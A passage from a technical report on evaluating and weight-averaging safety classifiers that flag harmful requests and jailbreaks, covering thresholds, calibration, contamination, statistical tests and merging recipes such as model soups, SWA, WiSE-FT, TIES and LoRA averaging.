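Removing all 14 shortcuts changed average AUC by only 0.1 points, so this result doesn't show that they caused the gap. Fomin suggests that other features compensated for them. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and they changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy, which removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 points on another. Because the mean can hide such differences, a test of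 averaging should also report results for every held-out source.

None of the seven remedies was weight averaging. Averaging repeated training runs on the same data would not have changed these linear probes, because their training is deterministic and gives the same weights every time.

### Thresholds on new sources

A classifier may rank new requests well and still perform badly because its threshold is wrong for them. In Fomin's tests, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. This is partly because flagging nearly everything gives a high F1 when nearly everything is malicious. But the best threshold was 0.01 for the deepset data, which is 37% malicious, and 0.73 for the jayavibhav data, which is 50% malicious, so the scores themselves must also have shifted between datasets.

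To measure the effect on false positives, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues set thresholds in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) so that jailbreak detectors would flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one of these detectors flagged between about 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it was attached to. The team used only 200 Dolly prompts to set the threshold, so about ten prompts determined it, and only two would at a target of 1%. False positives can also rise on new replies from AI agents. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies flagged 15 of 192 new ones from one model and 69 of 192 from another.

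In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, choosing a new threshold using real users' prompts improved control of false positives. An operator can do the same after deployment, but can then no longer treat the source of those prompts as held out. *Gate AI* (2026) suggests a check that can be done before deployment. It sets one threshold for all sources, using scores from classifiers that did not train on the requests they were scoring, then calculates the threshold each source would have needed for the same false-positive rate. If these thresholds are far apart, a single threshold is unlikely to suit a new source.

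Small changes in the false-positive rate matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a classifier has 80% recall. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 80 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so precision is 80/1,079, or 7.4%. At 3%, it flags 2,997 harmless requests and precision falls to 80/3,077, or 2.6%. A reviewer would have to read about 38 flagged requests to find a harmful one, up from about 13. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same change would reduce precision only from 98.8% to 96.4%, which would be easy to overlook.

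### When averaging changes the score scale

Averaging can itself cause a threshold problem by changing the scale of the scores, as it did in the toy network. The invented scores below show two such cases. The first average halves the ingredient's logit margin (the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit) on every request, and the second doubles it. The ingredient and both averages rank the requests in the same order.

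| Request | Ingredient | Average with halved margins | Average with doubled margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Harmful | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Harmful | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Harmful | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Harmless | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Harmless | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Harmful | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Harmless | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Recall at 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

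Neither average is better or worse than the ingredient at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But if the developer keeps the ingredient's threshold of 0.65, averaging appears to lower recall from 60% to 40% in one case and raise it to 80% in the other. The developer can't tell from the false-positive rate that this is misleading, because none of the models flags a harmless request at this threshold.

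The solution is to set each model's threshold by the same rule, such as "flag 1% of familiar harmless requests", instead of using the same threshold for every model. A rule that gave 0.65 for the ingredient model would give about 0.58 for the first average and 0.78 for the second. All three models would then catch the same three harmful requests.

In practice, weight averaging is unlikely to scale every score by the same factor, and its effect may differ on new sources. Two results are therefore worth reporting for each held-out source. Recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold chosen on familiar data show what an operator would have experienced. Recall at a matched false-positive rate shows whether the ranking improved, although the developer needs the held-out labels to compute it.

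Scores can also be unreliable as probabilities. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the requests it gives a harm probability of 0.8 are harmful. Researchers often measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its number of predictions.

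*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine guard models tended to be overconfident and were significantly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model had a calibration error of 4 to 8 points on four familiar prompt benchmarks and 39 to 49 points on agent transcripts and unfamiliar policies. Most request classifiers will face smaller changes in inputs and policies than these.

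Temperature scaling, a standard fix, divides the logits by a constant chosen on validation data, so it could undo the halving or doubling in the table. But when Pham and colleagues applied it to their own guard, errors of 12 to 22 points remained on the unfamiliar formats, probably because a constant that suits familiar data may not suit new data.

### Contamination and its look-alikes

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close copies of them. It is hard to prove from scores alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The nine models with separately reported results all did worse on the new prompts, with drops ranging from 6.5 points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B to 57 points for Qwen3Guard-8B.

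These drops are in accuracy, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. By the study's totals, 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything would therefore do worse on the new set even if the prompts were no harder. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, flagged 21.8% of harmful prompts over the whole test and allowed 97.3% of harmless ones. With those rates on both sets, its accuracy would have been 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. Its actual scores were 51.1% and 24.8%, so the mix accounts for most of its 26-point drop. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives 86% and 83%, so the mix accounts for only about 3 points of its 57-point drop.

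Contamination may explain the rest of Qwen3Guard's drop, though the study acknowledges it cannot prove this. The new prompts were also of a different kind, written to sound like legitimate business or research. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Many people would call this harmless without more context, so part of the drop may come from disagreement about labels.

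*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. Protectai-v2, a public detector with 184 million parameters, had an F1 of 1.000 on the team's own 50 prompts but 0.000 on 200 prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, half of them harmful. The team's prompts were generated by a language model and may reproduce known attacks. The team sees the drop as evidence of memorisation.

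But the zero is largely a result of the threshold. At the reported setting, the detector flagged none of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.600, which is poor but better than chance. The team describes the F1 as the highest over a sweep of thresholds, and this cannot be right for a full sweep. A threshold low enough to flag all 200 prompts would give 50% precision and 100% recall, and so an F1 of 0.667. The sweep must have stopped before it reached such a threshold. (GuardNet's own best F1 on these prompts, 0.714, is not far above 0.667 either.)

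The detector's developers trained it to detect prompt injection, while JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests. Fomin tested what appears to be the same model and found that it flagged 73.6% of jailbreaks but none of the plain harmful requests. This mismatch could explain the collapse without any memorisation.

GuardNet is an output ensemble of three small networks. Its F1 on the 50 prompts rose from 0.77 to 0.92 when the team moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. A careless evaluator could attribute a gain of this size to weight averaging.

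A better defence against contamination is to reserve new requests before development starts. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 requests and scored them once, after their guard was final. All 156 were attacks, so they cannot be used to measure the false-positive rate. Requests written after the pretrained model's release are better still, because a developer usually cannot search that model's training data for older ones.

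If the pretrained model's training data included the test requests, this may distort a test of averaging less than it distorts a leaderboard. The averaged classifier and the classifiers it combines all start from the same pretrained model, so the contamination should help all of them. But it can hide a real improvement, since a classifier that already catches 99% of harmful requests can gain at most one percentage point.

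### The baselines an averaging claim needs

A gain over one arbitrary fine-tune is not enough to show that averaging helps. A convincing study would compare the averaged classifier with four baselines:

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The mean result of the single ingredients | Whether averaging beats a typical training run |
| The best ingredient, chosen without the held-out source | Whether averaging beats simply picking a good run |
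| An output ensemble of the same ingredients | Whether averaging weights loses accuracy compared with averaging scores |
| One model trained on all the ingredients' data | Whether the gain comes from averaging or from extra data |

For the first baseline, the developer computes each ingredient's recall and takes the mean. For the second, the developer must make a choice using validation data from the training sources.

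An averaged classifier can be useful even if the output ensemble is slightly better, because it takes much less compute to run. But if the ensemble does much better, the individual classifiers' weights may be too far apart to average well.

The fourth baseline matters most when the ingredients have different training data. If one ingredient learned from chat requests and another from coding requests, their average might beat both on a held-out source simply because it draws on both datasets, and a single model trained on the combined data might do better still. The use of both datasets might also explain the gain from averaging in HaloGuard 2.0, whose two ingredients had different training data. If all the ingredients used the same data, this baseline is a single well-tuned run on that data, ideally with as much compute for tuning as for training the ingredients.

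All the models should go through the same test software. When Oblakov and colleagues ran their guard on the same 945 responses in two test setups, one setup produced 15 more false positives and one more miss than the other. Because only 6.5% of the responses were harmful, these few extra errors lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568.

### Paired comparisons and fresh seeds

Two classifiers tested on the same requests usually agree on most of them, so the useful results are the ones where they differ. Suppose an averaged classifier and one of its ingredients have the same false-positive rate, and a developer runs both on 1,000 harmful requests. The average catches 40 that the ingredient misses, but misses 30 that the ingredient catches, so its recall is 1 percentage point higher.

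McNemar's test measures whether such a difference could easily be chance. If the classifiers were equally good, each of the 70 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other. With b = 40 and c = 30,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 10 / √70 ≈ 1.2

A common standard is that z should be at least 1.96, so this result is too weak to establish an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from about −0.6 to +2.6 points. If the proportions stayed the same, z would reach 1.96 with about 2,700 harmful requests. The paired test still needs fewer requests than testing the two classifiers on separate sets. At 80% recall, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points with separate sets of 1,000, compared with 0.8 for the paired test.

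Near-duplicate requests can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If every request appeared four times, the averaged classifier would fix 160 misses and create 120, and z would be 2.4. The result would appear significant, even though the gain would still be 1 point and the copies would add no new information.

McNemar's test accounts only for the choice of requests. It treats both classifiers as fixed, so it cannot show whether another average, made the same way from different training runs, would also do better. To find out, the developer has to repeat the whole process with new seeds. Drawing several groups of eight from one pool of ten fine-tuned models would not be enough, because the groups would share most of their models.

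Suppose a developer makes five averages, each from eight new fine-tuned models, and compares each average's recall on a held-out source with the mean recall of the eight models in it. The differences are +1.0, −0.6, +2.1, +0.3 and +1.2 points. A developer who had made only the third average would have reported a gain of 2.1 points, but the mean across all five is +0.8. With only five values, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +2.1, which includes zero, so the developer needs more repeats.

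This kind of testing requires many training runs. Five averages of eight ingredients need 40 fine-tunes, and leaving out each of six sources in turn would bring the total to 240. That is feasible for probes and small encoders but may not be for a guard model with billions of parameters. If the developer held out the same two or three sources throughout, each ingredient would need to be trained only once, but the result would depend more on which sources the developer chose.

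## How to train and average the classifiers

The basic recipe is to average several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Some variants need less compute because they use only one training run, while more elaborate ones use validation data to choose which models to include. Nearly all the evidence on these recipes comes from image or general text classification, so applying it to request classifiers involves some guesswork.

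### A common starting model

All the ingredients should start from the same pretrained checkpoint, which usually keeps their weights close enough to average. They also need the same tokenizer, instruction text around each request and label order. If the first output means "safe" in one ingredient and "unsafe" in another, averaging will largely cancel what the two have learned.

Training can start from a general language model or an existing guard model. A guard model needs less further training, which should keep the classifiers' weights closer together, but the classifiers will probably also share more of its mistakes. Broad pretraining seems to help. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging improved image models less when the models had been pretrained on a smaller, less varied dataset.

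### What to vary between ingredients

The simplest thing to change is the random seed, which typically controls the order of the training data and the dropout. Wortsman and colleagues averaged two copies of CLIP that differed only in their seeds. Each copy scored about 45.1% on the five unfamiliar image datasets, and the averaged model scored 46.5%. They also averaged three copies trained with minimal, medium and strong random distortions of the training images. These copies scored between 43.2% and 43.8%, and the averaged model scored 48.0%. The third model explains some of the larger gain, but probably not most of it. For requests, the equivalent might be adding typos, changing the capitalisation or paraphrasing, in a different mix for each ingredient.

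Learning rates can vary too, within limits. When the CLIP models had low learning rates, weight averages and output ensembles performed about equally, but neither did very well. Both did well at moderate rates. At high rates the weight averages did worse than the ensembles, probably because the models' weights were too far apart. Within these limits, a developer may not need to find the best setting, because averaging two models from the ends of a range usually beat the best single model from anywhere in it. But averaging models that differ in only one setting does not always help. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from doing this with image models.

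A developer can also give each ingredient a different subset of the training sources, so that fewer ingredients learn a shortcut that exists in only one source. In the simplified calculation from *WARM*, if a fraction p of runs learn a feature, it has p² of its full strength in the weight average. If there are six sources and each of six ingredients leaves out a different one, five ingredients can learn the shortcut, and it keeps (5/6)², or 69%, of its strength. If each ingredient trains on only half the sources, the shortcut keeps 25%. However, useful features that exist in only one source weaken by the same amount, and each ingredient has less training data.

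### How many ingredients to train

By the earlier variance formula, no number of ingredients whose scores have correlation r can remove more than 1 − r of the variance. The share of this possible reduction that M ingredients achieve is

[(1 − r) − (1 − r)/M] / (1 − r) = 1 − 1/M

The share of the possible reduction achieved with M ingredients does not depend on r. Averaging two ingredients gives 50% of it, four give 75%, eight give 88% and 32 give 97%. Because training compute rises in proportion to M, four to eight ingredients is a reasonable place to start.

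Larger pools of models make sense when the training runs already exist. Developers often try dozens of settings, keep the best model and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues built their averages from searches of this kind, so the averages needed no extra training. Their selection method kept 5 of the 72 CLIP models and 14 of 58 versions of a larger image model.

### Uniform, greedy and learned averages

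A uniform average includes every ingredient with equal weight. It needs no validation data, but one bad ingredient can ruin it. The greedy average, which Wortsman and colleagues call a greedy soup, adds ingredients one at a time and keeps only those that do not lower the validation score:

```
sort the ingredients by validation score, best first
kept = [the best ingredient]
for each remaining ingredient m:
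    if score(average(kept + [m])) >= score(average(kept)):
        add m to kept
return average(kept)
```

Ranking 32 ingredients takes 32 validation runs, and testing the averages takes 31 more. On the validation data, the result scores at least as high as the best single ingredient, because the method starts from that ingredient and rejects any addition that lowers the score. On new data, the result may score lower than that ingredient.

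A learned average goes further and uses gradient descent to find the best weight α_m for each ingredient, along with a scaling constant β. It minimises the loss ℓ over the labelled validation examples (x_j, y_j):

Σ_j ℓ( β f(x_j, Σ_m α_m θ_m), y_j )

The weights α_m are positive and sum to one. The method has to hold all the ingredients in memory at once, about 3.2 billion parameters for eight copies of LeanGuard and 64 billion for eight copies of an 8-billion-parameter guard.

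For CLIP, the more carefully fitted averages did better than the uniform average on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones. The uniform average scored 80.0% on ImageNet and 51.5% on the five other datasets. The greedy average scored 81.0% and 50.8%, and a learned average with separate weights for each layer scored 81.4% and 50.9%.

The choice between uniform and greedy averaging mattered much more on text. Wortsman and colleagues ran 32 fine-tunes of BERT and T5 on each of four tasks, with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of epochs and seeds. The tasks were recognising paraphrases (MRPC), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), judging grammar (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2).

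| Model and task | Best single model | Uniform average | Greedy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, MRPC | 88.3 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| BERT-base, RTE | 61.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 |
| BERT-base, CoLA | 59.1 | 0.0 | 59.1 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 92.5 | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| T5-base, MRPC | 91.8 | 86.4 | 92.4 |
| T5-base, RTE | 78.3 | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| T5-base, CoLA | 58.8 | 12.3 | 60.2 |
| T5-base, SST-2 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

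CoLA scores are correlations, so BERT's score means that its uniform average judged grammar no better than guessing. The team suggests that the wide range of settings may be the cause. Learning rates ran from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ on a logarithmic scale, so about a third of the runs had rates above 10⁻⁴, where averaging already failed for CLIP. The result is therefore a reason not to average a whole hyperparameter search without checking the runs first, but it is little evidence about a uniform average of eight well-trained runs.

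Greedy averaging helps less on text than on images. The largest gain is 1.4 points, for T5 on CoLA (the paper prints 0.4, but the two scores differ by 1.4). The gains of 0.7 and 0.8 points on RTE each come from two more correct answers, because RTE has only 277 validation examples. Across five sizes of BERT and T5, the greedy average beat the best single model in 10 of 20 cases and tied in the rest. The team appears to have selected the models and scored the average on the same validation set. If so, the average could not have done worse than the best single model, and even these small gains are slightly optimistic.

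When Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 image models that differed only in their seeds, ensembling their outputs improved calibration over a single model, but averaging their weights did not substantially improve it. This is another reason to reset the threshold after averaging.

### When greedy selection rejects a useful ingredient

Greedy selection on familiar data can reject an ingredient that would have helped on new requests. In the invented example below, ingredients A and B were trained on all the sources, and ingredient C on all but a set of forum posts in which the harmful requests happen to be full of slang. C therefore relies less on slang as a sign of harm. All recall figures are at a false-positive rate of 1%.

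| Model | Recall on familiar requests | Recall on a new source |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 60% |
| B | 89.6% | 61% |
| C | 87.5% | 64% |
| Average of A and B | 90.4% | 63% |
| Average of A, B and C | 90.1% | 67% |

The greedy method starts with A and accepts B because recall on familiar requests rises from 90.0% to 90.4%. It rejects C because adding it would lower recall to 90.1%. The developer ends up with 63% recall on the new source instead of 67%. If the validation set has 1,000 harmful requests, the drop that ruled out C amounts to three requests, which could easily be chance.

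Validation scores can mislead in practice too. In *PairCLIP-SWA* (Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors for faked photographs, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, 98.43%, scored 88.85% on a separate test set and rejected 21.1% of the genuine photographs. A weight average that came last in validation scored 94.76% on the test set. The test images came from the same benchmark, so even a modest change of data reversed the ranking.

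Some screening is still necessary, because training runs occasionally fail. In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* (2021), one of five sentiment classifiers reached 90.83% on the development set, compared with the published 94.9% for the same model. Training with five more seeds confirmed that it was an outlier. A sensible compromise is to drop classifiers that clearly failed, by a rule fixed in advance such as "more than two points below the median", and average the rest.

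A developer who wants to choose the ingredients more carefully can hold one source out of training and compare them on it. The final test must then use a different held-out source. Holding out a source for selection leaves less training data, but it favors ingredients that do well on requests unlike those they were trained on.

### Averaging checkpoints from one run

A developer who can afford only one training run can average checkpoints from it. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps a running mean of the weights during the later part of training:

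```
average = current weights
n = 1
every K training steps:
    average = (n × average + current weights) / (n + 1)
    n = n + 1
```

An exponential moving average (EMA) gives more weight to recent checkpoints. At each update it computes

average ← γ × average + (1 − γ) × current weights

where γ is slightly below 1. Its memory is roughly 1/(1 − γ) updates long, so γ = 0.99 averages over about the last 100. Both methods need only one extra copy of the weights. A third option is to store the last few checkpoints and take their plain mean.

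Lu, Kobyzev and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models via Stochastic Weight Averaging*, adapted SWA to fine-tuning. They usually began averaging halfway through training, kept the learning rate constant and fairly high from then on, and took checkpoints after a fixed number of steps instead of once per epoch. They note that in an earlier study, SWA without such changes tended to do worse than ordinary fine-tuning on language tasks. With the changes, the average test score of DistilRoBERTa, a small encoder, rose from 81.3 to 82.2 on seven text classification tasks, none of which tested it on a new source. Scores improved on every task, by between 0.4 and 1.9 points.

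Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant test for unfamiliar text in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*. Their classifiers, built on the encoder RoBERTa-base, predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, with five seeds each. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

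| Training data | Test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | SWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | MNLI, first set of genres | 77.31% (0.57) | 79.67% (0.37) |
| SNLI | MNLI, second set of genres | 77.40% (0.78) | 79.44% (0.19) |
| SNLI | SICK | 57.08% (0.77) | 57.09% (0.32) |
| MNLI | SNLI | 82.84% (0.74) | 84.15% (0.35) |
| MNLI | SICK | 56.63% (0.94) | 56.17% (0.60) |

SWA added 1.3 to 2.4 points in three of the five tests, compared with 0.7 to 1.1 points on the training datasets' own test sentences. The gains in those three tests are several times larger than chance variation between seeds would explain. On SICK, a dataset built by rules to test logical inference, SWA made no clear difference and accuracy stayed near 57%. Results varied less between seeds in all five tests, which fits the theory that averaging reduces variance. The SICK results look more like an error that all the checkpoints share.

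It is less clear how much of a run to average. Ajroldi and colleagues got the best results from a window covering about 1% of training, while Lu and colleagues often averaged the whole second half. Training on LeanGuard's 127,465 conversations for three epochs in batches of 32 would take about 12,000 steps, so the first approach would average over the last 120 steps and the second over the last 6,000.

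The learning rate may explain the difference. Ajroldi and colleagues mostly used a learning rate that falls towards zero. They found that averaging has a similar effect to lowering the rate, because both reduce the noise in the weights. Much of the benefit of averaging therefore disappears by the end of such a run. With a constant rate, the weights keep moving, so a long average has more noise to remove. In their tests, averaging could not fully replace a falling rate, and combining the two worked best. None of their tasks was text classification.

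There are ways to avoid setting the window by hand. *SeWA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives each of the last k checkpoints a mask m_i of 0 or 1 and averages only the K checkpoints with a mask of 1:

average = (1/K) Σ m_i θ_i

The method learns the masks by gradient descent, using a continuous approximation of the yes-or-no choice. Like greedy selection, it can only favour checkpoints that do well on the data used to choose them.

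Developers can also average the checkpoints within each run and then average the resulting models across runs. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging across runs still improved image models after the checkpoints within each run had been averaged.

### Interpolating between the original and fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can make a model better on its training sources but worse elsewhere. WiSE-FT, a method that several of the *Model soups* researchers introduced in 2021, tries to recover some of the loss by mixing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

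θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_tuned

The result is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. This method needs only one fine-tuning run, and testing values of α in steps of 0.1 takes 11 validation runs. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging several fine-tuned CLIP models gave a better combination of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images than interpolating any one of them with the original model. Mixing those averages with the original model further improved accuracy on unfamiliar images.

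WiSE-FT assumes that the original model can already do the task. This is true of CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning, but not of a general encoder with a new, untrained classification head. The method suits a developer who is adapting an existing guard model to a new policy or fine-tuning a language model that can already answer "safe" or "unsafe" when asked. HaloGuard 2.0 is the equal average of a guard model and a further fine-tuned copy of it, which amounts to WiSE-FT with α = 0.5.

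Choosing α on familiar data will usually give a value close to 1, because the fine-tuned model has learned from similar requests. It is safer to fix α in advance or choose it on data from a source that neither model trained on.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, mix the weights more selectively. Their method, MonoSoup, uses singular value decomposition to split the change that fine-tuning made to each layer into strong and weak directions. It then scales the two groups differently, using coefficients computed from the layer's structure. They tested it on CLIP under distribution shifts and on Qwen language models with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and report that it keeps much of the benefit of averaging many models.

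### Task vectors, TIES and DARE

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights:

τ_m = θ_m − θ_0

Here θ_0 is the common starting model. Developers can add task vectors from different models to the starting weights, scaled by a constant λ:

θ_merged = θ_0 + λ Σ τ_m

Setting λ = 1/M gives the uniform average, and using a single task vector gives WiSE-FT with α = λ. Larger values of λ let a developer add several skills at close to full strength, but move the merged model farther from the starting point.

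TIES merges task vectors that conflict. It first sets the smaller entries of each vector to zero, keeping, for example, the largest 20%. For each parameter, it then finds the sign with the larger total and averages only the non-zero entries with that sign. The invented entries below are those left after the first step.

| Parameter | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Plain mean | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
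| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.07 | −0.35 |

DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. If p = 0.9, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0 with probability 0.9 and 5.0 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is still 0.5. The developer then merges the resulting vectors by averaging or with TIES. DARE is based on the assumption that fine-tuning spreads what the model learns over many small, redundant changes, so that a random tenth of them can replace the full set.

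Both methods make most sense when the models have learned different tasks. A change that only one model made may then be a useful skill, and TIES keeps it at full strength, as in the second row. With repeated fine-tunes of one request classifier, such a change is more likely to be a quirk of one run, which the plain mean would shrink to a third. TIES could therefore undo part of the expected benefit of averaging. This is an inference from how TIES works, and a developer could easily test it by merging the same models with TIES and with the plain mean.

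### What each recipe costs and assumes

All these recipes produce one model that costs no more to run than a single ingredient. They differ in what they need beforehand.

| Recipe | Training runs | Extra work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | M | Almost none | Every ingredient is good and close enough to the others |
| Greedy average | M | Up to 2M − 1 validation runs | Validation data predict performance on new requests |
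| Learned average | M | Training with all M models in memory | The same, with more numbers fitted to the validation data |
| SWA or EMA | 1 | One extra copy of the weights | Late checkpoints differ in useful ways |
| WiSE-FT | 1 | A validation run for each α | The original model can already do the task |
| TIES or DARE | M | Little computation, but more settings to choose | Much of each task vector is redundant |

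The best first attempt at improving recall on unfamiliar requests seems to be removing any failed runs, then uniformly averaging four to eight ingredients trained with moderate learning rates. SWA is the natural alternative when even four runs cost too much.

### Mismatched classification heads

An encoder classifier needs a classification head, the small matrix that turns the encoder's final vector into scores. Libraries usually initialize the head with random numbers, so classifiers trained with different seeds start with different heads. Fine-tuning then adapts each encoder to its own head, so the averaged encoder may not work well with the averaged head.

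A simple model shows how bad this can be. Suppose head m reads harm along a direction u_m of length 1, and fine-tuning teaches its encoder to move harmful requests a distance s in that direction. Each ingredient then gives a harmful request a score of s. After averaging both parts, the score is

(s/M²) Σ_i Σ_j u_i · u_j

If all the heads start with the same weights, every product u_i · u_j is about 1 and the score stays at s. If they start with different random weights, the products with i ≠ j are close to 0, because random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Only the M terms with i = j remain, and the score falls to s/M. Averaging eight classifiers would then reduce a logit margin of 4 to 0.5 and the probability of "unsafe" from 0.98 to 0.62, which is below HaloGuard 1.0's threshold of 0.65. In real training the heads adapt to the data, so the drop is likely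 to be smaller.

The simplest way to give every classifier the same starting head is to create one random head, save it, and load it at the start of each run. A developer can also train the head first while the encoder stays fixed, then start every run from that head, as Wortsman and colleagues did for most of their CLIP models.

Lenin and colleagues also initialized the head of HaloGuard 2.0 to zero, but they did so because the usual random values had produced initial scores so large that training collapsed and the model gave the same prediction for every input. They trained the second ingredient starting from the first, including its head, so the two heads were bound to be compatible.

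A classifier can also be trained without adding a new head. In their text experiments, Wortsman and colleagues rewrote each task so that BERT filled in a missing word and T5 wrote out the answer. Generative guards that answer "safe" or "unsafe" already work this way.

### Averaging LoRA updates

LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by keeping a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learning an update to it, BA, where B and A are two much smaller matrices. The training software saves B and A rather than their product, but averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately does not give the average update.

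Take the smallest possible case, in which B and A are single numbers. One run learns the pair (1, 1) and another learns (−1, −1). Both updates equal 1, so their average is 1. But the averaged factors are 0 and 0, and their product is 0, so the averaged model has lost everything that both runs learned. For any two runs, the error is

½ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) − ½ (B₁ + B₂) × ½ (A₁ + A₂) = ¼ (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

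The error is small if the two A factors or the two B factors are nearly equal. Starting every run from the same A and B therefore helps, but an error remains if both change during training.

The correct method is to compute the product B_m A_m for each ingredient, including any scaling constant the software applies, then average the products and add the result to W. The average of M updates may not fit in a single adapter of the original size. A developer who needs a separate adapter can place the B matrices side by side, stack the A matrices and divide one of the two combined matrices by M. This gives the exact average in an adapter M times as large. The developer can also use the same fixed A in every run and train only B, which makes averaging the B matrices exact.

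Mismatched heads cause problems for the same reason: the score depends on the product of two parts that have adapted to each other. But a developer cannot fix them by averaging products, because the encoder's layers are nonlinear.

Shared weights can cause a similar error. Many language models use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, and Wortsman and colleagues warn that code that averages models in place must account for this. If the shared matrix is stored under two names, the code may average it twice. For ingredients with weights p and q, the first pass gives (p + q)/2 and the second gives p/4 + 3q/4.

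To catch the LoRA and shared-weight errors, the developer can compare each full weight matrix in the averaged model, including any LoRA update, with the mean of the same matrices in the ingredients. This is a better check than averaging two identical copies of a model, because both errors still give the right answer when the copies are the same. Neither check catches mismatched heads, since the arithmetic is correct. They are more likely to show up when the averaged model does much worse than its ingredients on familiar validation data.

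## What has been measured when guard models are merged

Researchers usually merge guard models to combine different abilities in one model, such as detecting jailbreaks and detecting hate speech. The models they merge therefore differ in training data, labels or language, not only in the random details of training. The published results are thus indirect evidence about averaging models from repeated runs of the same fine-tuning, but they still help estimate how large a gain to expect and how often something other than merging explains it.

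### DynamoAI's UniGuard

O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, describe three kinds of classifier from the company DynamoAI. A TaskGuard is an encoder fine-tuned on up to 5,000 examples for one policy, such as a ban on tax advice. A MultiTaskGuard trains first on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, with a description of the relevant policy in each input. It then needs fewer than 1,000 examples of a particular policy. UniGuard is the result of merging TaskGuards and MultiTaskGuards. (The UniGuard of Pham and colleagues, whose calibration errors came up earlier, is a different system.)

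The team searches for a good mixture separately for each policy, so the UniGuard scores appear to come from several merged models. The search starts with up to six models that have the best validation scores, then repeats these steps up to 50 times:

1. Draw a random weight for each model and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
2. Choose which parameters to merge, for example all of them, only the attention layers, or everything except the classification layer.
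3. Merge the models and measure F1 on validation data.
4. Adjust the odds so that models from successful mixtures tend to get larger weights.

The last step uses Thompson sampling. Each model j has a beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters α_j and β_j that start at 1. After a mixture with weights w_j scores an F1 of F, the updates are

α_j ← α_j + F w_j

β_j ← β_j + (1 − F) w_j

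A model with weight 0.7 in a mixture that scores 0.96 gains 0.672 in α and 0.028 in β, so its next weight is likely to be higher. But nearly every mixture scores well, so the rule raises every model's expected weight, and the rescaled weights gradually become more equal. The search probably tries very uneven mixtures mainly in its early steps.

The best mixtures usually merged only the attention layers, or everything except the classification layer, and took the embeddings and classification layer from the single best model. This fits the earlier warning about averaging mismatched classification layers.

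### Separating merging from multi-task training

The table gives average F1 before and after merging. The first two rows use a multilingual encoder and seven public datasets, and the next two use the encoder RoBERTa-large and six of those datasets. DynaGuardrail is the company's own benchmark and has four test sets.

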